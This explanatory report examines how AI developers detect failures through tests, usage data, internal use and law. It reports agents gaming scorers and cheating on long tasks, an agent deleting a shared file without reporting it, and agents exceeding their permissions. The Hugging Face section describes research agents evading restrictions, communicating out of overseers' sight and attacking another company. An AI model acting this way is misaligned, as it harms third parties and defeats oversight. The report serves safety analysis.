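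This failure was hard to find because it affected a small share of users and emerged in long conversations. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 1,000 typical users would include one or two such people in a week, and perhaps nobody whose conversation ran long enough for the safeguards to weaken. A small, monitored trial like the one that worked well for OpenAI's long-running model would probably have missed the problem. The failure needed both wide and deep use to appear, a combination Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for in their model. People in crisis are also poorly placed to report it.

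OpenAI introduced fixes in stages. In September 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a 120-day programme, including a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. By October, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI also began testing every new model for emotional reliance, meaning attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of other relationships or obligations. It saw possible signs of this in 0.15% of weekly users.

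The problem then turned out to extend across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026, deals with warning signs that are scattered over separate conversations and may each look innocent alone. The company now keeps short, temporary notes on earlier signs of serious risk. In difficult test cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model by then, this improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The work carried over from one model to the next, as it is supposed to under iterative deployment. But thirteen months had passed since the first known harm, and OpenAI had released five flagship models in the last nine of those months.

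The case that took longest to become known may not be a failure. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, and used it on some days and not on others. A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If AI made them less attentive without it, the effect appeared within three months, but the medical world heard about it more than three years later.

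Zhou lists good reasons for doubt. The study was observational, the two groups of patients differed, and it did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found more while they used AI and showed no significant change after it was removed. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls its results reassuring.

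The Norwegian trial has the better design because it followed the same doctors throughout, but it does not rule out a modest loss. The lower end of its margin of error for experienced doctors is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Sánchez, who reviewed the wider literature in October 2026, considers the Polish result a signal to investigate. Almost five years after the clinics installed the system, researchers still cannot say with confidence whether it caused the harm.

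Part of the reason is that this harm, if real, occurs while the AI is switched off. The maker of the software would see only doctors using it successfully. An accounts department that has let a model pay its invoices for two years could have the same problem. Nobody would find out whether the staff could still do the work until an outage, because the model's record would show nothing wrong.

### Whether tests now find such failures sooner

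Testers may be able to find some of these failures, and simple fixes for them, by putting an agent through long tasks before release. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and chained tasks together to imitate longer work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains within the model's reach. A simple tightening of the test environment cut the cheating rate by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without lowering the models' success.

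METR also found cheating on long tasks. A second-hand summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), gives METR's figure as at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Those runs would have raised the agents' scores if nobody had checked how the agents succeeded. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a model to check each agent's full trajectory for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

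In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

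The scenarios capture some of what deep integration brings. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that they span 11 environments, and that Gray Swan counts tampering with the score, crossing a boundary, and undermining the purpose of a task as cheating. In one example, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. This is similar to the Replit failure, but nobody lost a database when Gray Swan found it. The figures for Astra were public about two weeks after the model's release, well within one release interval.

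The tracker also opened on the day Google began redirecting Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A firm that had spent a year integrating the older model could now learn that the replacement had the highest cheating rate of the 20 models, but the firm would also need the older model's score to compare the two.

It is less clear how much reassurance a low score provides. If a firm gave GPT-6.2 Astra 250 such tasks a month and the rate held, the firm should expect two cheats a month. Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, and a behaviour that occurs in one run in twenty has only a 23% chance of appearing in five runs. Thaman's results suggest that the rate may rise on harder work, and Vaid's suggest that it may rise when agents see one another's output. Gray Swan does keep its test items private, so developers cannot easily train on them.

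Tests for cheating also cover a limited part of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. Only 6.0% concern reward hacking in the narrow sense, while 43.4% concern agents that did more than their users wanted and 17.2% concern destructive actions. It rates 3.4% of the incidents as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified these reports, and they come from sites that programmers favour, so they are weak evidence about accounts departments. But they indicate that customers are still discovering failures like Replit's a year after Replit fixed its own.

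Testing a model by itself cannot show how it affects the people who use it. That requires measuring how well they work with the system and then without it, as Pedersen and colleagues did. They began in November 2021, finished collecting data in June 2025 and published a year later.

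## What developers can see through usage data

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can gather evidence much faster than Pedersen and colleagues did, because every request and answer passes through its systems. The usage data it collects automatically could therefore reveal failures that customers don't report and journalists don't cover. But the developer needs a way to study millions of private conversations, and it will find only failures that leave a trace in the conversations it can study.

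### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic studies usage data with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Staff could not simply read users' conversations, because people share sensitive information with Claude and send millions of messages a day (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Claude models read them instead, and analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations.

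Suppose a clerk asks Claude to check a list of invoices against a bank statement. Clio first extracts "facets" of the conversation, such as its language, length and task. It can count the messages directly, but it uses a small Claude model to describe the task, with instructions to leave out private details. The description might be "reconcile supplier invoices with bank payments". Clio then turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means groups the embeddings around shared centres.

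Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the descriptions and writes a title and a short summary. Another model checks each summary and removes the group if the summary reveals private details. Clio arranges the rest in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad heading and work down to a narrow group such as invoices.

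To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio sorted them by topic with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so money is not the obstacle. But the 94% measures how well Clio recognises a conversation's topic, which is much easier than noticing that something went wrong in it.

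For safety work, Anthropic switches off two of these protections by keeping the small groups and skipping the final privacy check, and it lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This revealed abuse that was hard to see in any one conversation. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless in itself, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. Others used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and several more were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts. It also used Clio to check its automatic misuse detectors, which had missed translations of explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

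Like the misuse of GPT-3, these abuses needed little adoption and happened many times. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare events and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. If the smallest permitted group were 50 conversations, for example, an ordinary study of 250,000 conversations would miss any use rarer than one in 5,000.

A developer can count rarer events if it knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a newer analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.002% of them, or about five conversations, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. The sample is large enough to show that this misuse was rare, but five cases are too few to show whether it was growing.

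Clio mainly shows what people ask for. OpenAI has tried to find failures by looking at how people react to the answers. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI models searched ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and kept the user waiting for hours.

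In another case, a user gave ambiguous instructions for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The user ran it, lost all their data and came back to complain. Sheahan notes that the failure would have been difficult to detect without that feedback. If the user had closed the window and restored a backup, the record would have looked like a successful exchange.

### Following agents

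In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic applied its privacy-preserving method to agents, using data from Claude Code and its API. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from beginning to end. The API serves thousands of other companies, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. For the API, it therefore studied 998,481 separate tool calls, which are single actions an agent takes, such as running a program or sending a message.

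In Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them. This is evidence for an adoption gap that comes from usage records rather than a survey.

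The records also show how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently moved from approving every action to watching for trouble. That works well in programming, where people can run the code to check it, but an accounts clerk has no similar way to check a payment that looks normal.

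On the API, Claude judged that 73% of the tool calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, which is about 8,000 actions in a sample of that size. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was. Almost half of all the calls came from software engineering. A newer Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people up to April 2026, so it too mainly adds to what the company knows about programming.

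### Testing a new model on old conversations

Developers can also use records from one model to test the next before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation through that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count how often each known kind occurs. After the release, the same graders measure the rates in actual use so the researchers can check their forecast.

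OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. The test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four models between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which are built from difficult prompts.

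The researchers found in retrospect that the audit would also have caught the only new misbehaviour OpenAI knows of in those ChatGPT records, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their worst forecast was for the same behaviour. They predicted GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they expect to reduce.

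The simulation was about as accurate overall as a cruder forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It came closer than that forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the kinds whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer for 8 of 11. The simulation therefore helps most when a new model's rates of misbehaviour differ from its predecessor's, which is when the predecessor's record is least reliable.

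Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, which matters because models may behave better when they detect a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all conventional tests as tests.

Developers can already rerun old failures on each new model. This method also uses ordinary requests, so it can reveal failures that the old model never had, before people adopt the new one. But any adoption gap in the records carries over to the simulation, so if people used the old model only for email, the simulation covers only email. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how the method would perform after a sudden, large jump in what models can do.

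The simulation also covers one reply at a time, whereas an agent's failure may develop over hundreds of steps. Each step may depend on files or websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has tried having a second model imitate the tools' responses. It replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, giving the second model the original session and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. When asked to pick the real session from a pair, another model chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This is promising for deep use, but it requires a complete record of the customer's files, which OpenAI had because the sessions were its own.

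Developers are unlikely to find rare failures in samples of usage data. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### What the records leave out

Each of these studies covers only some of a developer's traffic. The table includes a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026 and described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. In the pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's use.

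| Study | Use it covers | Use it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clio (2024) | Individuals' chats on Claude.ai | Team, Enterprise and API customers, though safety runs add some API traffic |
| Agent autonomy (2026) | Claude Code sessions; single tool calls on the API | The links between API calls |
| Outside researchers' pilot (2026) | Individuals' chats; Claude Code sessions of individuals who had opted in | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
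| OpenAI's simulated deployment (2026) | ChatGPT conversations of users who allow OpenAI to learn from them | Enterprise, API, temporary chats, coding sessions in Codex and any conversation with an attached file |

OpenAI left out attached files for technical reasons, but this severely affects the invoice example. The sample excludes a clerk who uploads an invoice as a file, but may include one who types in the figures.

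Developers lack some usage data because they have agreed not to keep it. Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not store a business customer's requests and answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced an alternative in September that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls, while safeguards still check for misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn, and until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. More than 100 customers in fields such as finance, health care, law and the public sector had helped develop it.

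Anthropic gave a safety reason for the change. Some recent misuse had involved stolen business credentials, and the company finds such misuse difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. The new system may therefore help catch thieves. It would help less with double payments, because an agent that pays a corrected invoice is doing what its owner asked, and the request doesn't look like abuse.

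Even a complete record of a conversation seldom shows its consequences. Clio cannot track what people do with Claude's answers, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered through the API took place. Some may have been simulations, and Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. A customer's staff may also review Claude's output later, in a system that Anthropic never sees. A developer would therefore overestimate harm if it counted every alarming action as harmful, and underestimate it if it assumed that every conversation that ended without visible problems was harmless.

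Failures are also harder to detect when people use a model through another company's product. Suppose a software firm builds an invoice service on Claude. A supplier's invoice arrives on Monday, and Claude pays it at the service's request. The corrected version arrives on Thursday, in a new request, and Claude pays that too. Each request looks like a success on its own. Anthropic would have to see both to notice the double payment, and a sample of single tool calls would almost never contain both. The software firm could connect the two payments, since it keeps the customer's account, but it may have no reason to tell Anthropic.

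Developers get no usage data from open-weight models that people run on their own computers. They can still study any version they host themselves, read public complaints and invite users to share their conversations. But people may run their own copy because they want privacy or want to avoid oversight, like some of the attackers that CrowdStrike tracks. Data from the hosted version would then be a poor guide to how those people use the model.

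Developers therefore tend to see less of how businesses use a model as those businesses integrate it more deeply. A developer can study individuals' chats most easily, sees only parts of API use, and may see nothing from a bank or hospital that has negotiated zero retention. Banking and health care are also the fields where mistakes do the most harm. This pattern of visibility is an inference from the rules that apply to each kind of customer, since none of the studies measures how deeply each customer has integrated the model.

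Coding agents are the main exception. Claude Code sessions can be long and give the model access to a person's files, yet Anthropic can follow them from start to finish. Developers can therefore see long-horizon work fairly well when it happens inside their own products, but they see much less when a model is deeply integrated into someone else's systems.

In the earlier example, the double-payment flaw took six months to appear across twenty firms. If the developer could study only five of those firms, the feedback lag would grow to two years, unless one of the others reported the problem first. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about ten flagship models in that time.

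### Who decides what becomes public

Developers choose which findings to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a reason to withhold usage data even when publishing it would serve the public, because competitors could use it to learn about their customers. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that companies release only the data they want others to see. One of these researchers, Anka Reuel, points out that no independent source can corroborate the data.

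Anthropic's pilot partly answered this objection. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. By contract, Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information and information that might help people break its rules, and the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that it altered or removed groups of conversations making up 3% to 4.3% of each study and released the rest publicly. It withheld descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards. But Anthropic's staff made the final decision about what to share.

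The Stanford group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), draws on 249,834 consumer conversations. By Anthropic's account, the group found that people delegated consequential tasks, ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of them. Legal and financial questions were prominent among these tasks. If this is right, consumers often use AI for more demanding work than tidying up emails. A developer may therefore learn more about high-stakes advice from consumers than about high-stakes actions from firms.

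The figure depends on Claude's judgement, however, and the researchers could not check it against the conversations. Anthropic warns that the wording of a question can change the result. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation without letting it answer "none", it will name one every time, and the study will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. Its own researchers normally revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups had to practise on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that contains more casual and creative use.

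Outsiders can also use WildChat to run tests like OpenAI's without access to private records. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 of its conversations. Their forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT records. About 64% of the time, the WildChat test correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less. But the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI cautions that use has changed since. It also cautions that the volunteers who shared their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects. Outsiders can learn little about agents from public data this old.

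Wider access also puts privacy at risk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider who planted conversations in a local copy of Clio could get past its protections. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers it impractical to exploit in the real system. Separately, after a privacy audit of the pilot, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. This will protect people better but also remove more of the unusual uses in which new failures might first appear.

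### What the law adds

Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents to the authorities. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB-53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, its staff, users' complaints, a regulator or the press. The company then judges how serious it is, investigates the cause, and decides whether the law requires a report.

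A company cannot report an incident it has not detected, and it makes the first judgement about whether an incident qualifies. A duty to report does not let the developer see how a customer with zero data retention uses its model, or how somebody uses an open-weight model on their own computer.

The duties also concern severe harm. The risks that OpenAI's framework covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Reporting double payments would therefore stay voluntary, even if they affected thousands of firms.

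The framework's timetable is slow compared with the pace of releases. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report that EU rules require it to keep on its most capable models. If it released a flagship every ten weeks, two or three new models would come out between these decisions. A serious incident can prompt an earlier update. At the routine review, however, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that will soon be surpassed, but many customers will keep using that model for a year or more.

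### Which known failures the data could have shown

The table applies these limits to failures that people have already recorded, and to the invented double payments.

| Failure | Could the developer's usage data have shown it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Yes, in ordinary chats, if somebody had measured flattery |
| GPT-5.1 uses its browser as a calculator | Yes, even before release |
| ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations | Partly; the conversations were there, but some warning signs lay in separate chats |
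| ChatGPT's Excel macro deletes a user's data | Only because the user came back and said so |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Replit could see it; the developer of the underlying model would see requests without knowing what the database was for |
| OpenAI's long-running model gets around restrictions | Yes, because OpenAI's own staff were the users |
| Attackers use AI agents to break into systems | Sometimes for closed models, though resellers hide the customer; no for open-weight ones |
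| Endoscopists find fewer growths without AI | No, because the possible harm occurs while the software is off |
| A model pays corrected invoices twice (invented) | Rarely, unless both invoices appear in one session |

The flattery case shows that having the data is not enough, because OpenAI had the conversations but was not measuring sycophancy. Sheahan's method might also have missed the flattery, because the method starts from conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and flattery tends to improve people's mood. A test on replayed conversations could have caught the change before release, but only if the audit had flagged flattery as misbehaviour.

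Usage data should have been more helpful with long conversations, which are well represented in OpenAI's simulation because it samples messages rather than whole conversations. A conversation with 300 user messages has 300 chances of being included. But an analysis that treats each conversation separately would still miss warning signs spread over several chats, a problem that OpenAI's temporary notes address.

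In the cases of Replit's database and the double payments, the customers have the evidence that the developer lacks. The software company knows which database was live, and the accounts department's bank statement shows both payments. To learn from such failures, a developer would have to persuade those customers to compare their records with its own.

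## Whether developers' own use can replace public experience

AI developers have complete records only of their own use of their models. When a company's staff give a model access to a database, the company knows which database it was, what the model did to it and what the repair cost. If this experience were enough to learn from, slow adoption by customers would matter little for safety, because staff would encounter each failure first.

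### Earlier and deeper use

Staff get new models before the public does. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one of the most useful dates for each model in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was the day most employees could use it. People who follow product launches miss that date, and a model the company never sells has no launch.

Staff also hand over far more work to AI than most customers do. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*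 (2026), drawing on a securities filing, reports that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though the filing may count code differently.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

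Developers sometimes integrate AI into their own work more deeply than a typical firm would allow for years. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. An agent that can do this has standing access to systems the whole company depends on, so the company would learn about deep integration from the agent's mistakes there.

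A developer can also stop its own use without breaking a contract, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. But stopping gets harder as staff come to rely on a model, as it does for a firm that has dismissed its accounts clerks. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months. A company that relied on models this heavily would probably go back to an older one rather than do without.

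### Narayanan's test

Narayanan said in 2025 that he would reconsider his view if staff at AI companies deferred to AI across many kinds of work, including procurement and payments. The 2026 figures show such deference in software and parts of research. Anthropic's staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. By May, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, although a Claude model judged whether it had succeeded.

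The 26% estimate comes closest to what he described, but people still supervised the work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals. It tested this on 129 moments chosen because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of them, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because of how the moments were chosen, the result shows improvement over time but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers. None of the figures covers procurement or payments.

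Success at research doesn't contradict Narayanan's speed limit, because a developer can practise research without customers. One of Anthropic's experiments even supports him, because its agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents were studying whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week.

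### Who is missing inside

Staff at AI companies are an extreme case of early users. A developer can statistically correct for a shortage of careless users only if its records include some, and they include none if everyone who uses the model inside the company is careful.

A developer could let a model pay the company's invoices, but it is one firm with one set of suppliers. If it received 25 corrected invoices a month and the model paid one in a thousand of them twice, the developer would need about ten years to be fairly sure of seeing the flaw. Staff use is better suited to finding failures that are common in demanding work, such as an agent that makes changes after being told to make none.

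Developers' own use is a poor way to find failures like the weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations. Even a large company would have only a handful of staff in crisis in any week, and they would be unlikely to confide in a system their employer monitors.

Internal use also doesn't give anyone outside the developer practice. The firm that starts checking its payments every week does so because a model has cost it money. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that the delays between releases used to give researchers and society time to probe new abilities, design better tests and harden their systems. Those delays help only if people outside the developer have a model to probe. Narayanan's argument about immunity makes the same point, and here he and the people who fear rapid progress want much the same thing.

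### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were in internal use throughout. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour separately in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

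In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. For much of this training, it gave the agents no internet access and no means of communicating. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages, and agents gradually turned the server into a message board. Two weeks later, an agent used the server to reach the internet. The agents' activity put the server out of service on 4 July. The security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages. Testing resumed before the team understood what the agents had been doing.

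The tests measured hacking skill, so OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have. On 8 July, agents that were stuck set up a new message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make. Of the agents that recognised the attack was outside their task, some refused to take part and others went ahead.

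Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents broke in on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after agents had spent days breaking into its internal network, and its investigators linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI therefore took nine days to recognise an attack by its own models. The alert came 68 days after the first note, which is about OpenAI's average interval between flagship models.

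An internal OpenAI team had seen part of it much sooner, in late May, when it observed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these observations were. The learning loop broke down between noticing the problem and reporting it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

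OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had concentrated monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, and that the monitors were "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". Computing demands may be part of the reason, since the expanded system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring techniques.

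The incident partly supports the view that developers' own use can replace public experience. OpenAI identified four kinds of misbehaviour behind the attack, including agents adopting goals from one another, and it is changing its training to address them. It also paused some training. No customer was using the model that drove most of the attack, and wider public adoption of earlier models would probably not have revealed what hundreds of agents do when they find one another. But the attack harmed another company, which shows that a model used only inside its developer can still do harm outside it. OpenAI had the power to stop the model, but could not use it until it noticed the problem.

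OpenAI also found that a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring about the product, but it also means that experience with a model under test conditions can be a poor guide to how it will behave for customers, and vice versa.

### What outsiders can see

Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail about the incident. OpenAI also chose to let in outside investigators. Two METR staff, including Cotra, and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI set the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier events in training and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope, so the outside investigators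 could not examine why the warning in May went no further.

The investigators had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR also disclosed that some of its decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by knowing that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

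A more regular arrangement is to place evaluators inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic pledged to do this first, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Altman followed in September with a promise of "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has the broadest published brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own controls, including during internal deployment.

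The access falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The team that saw the message board in May was such a source. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

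Transluce describes the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore get independent findings only about models it can already use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's general principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication, which is normal practice with security flaws.

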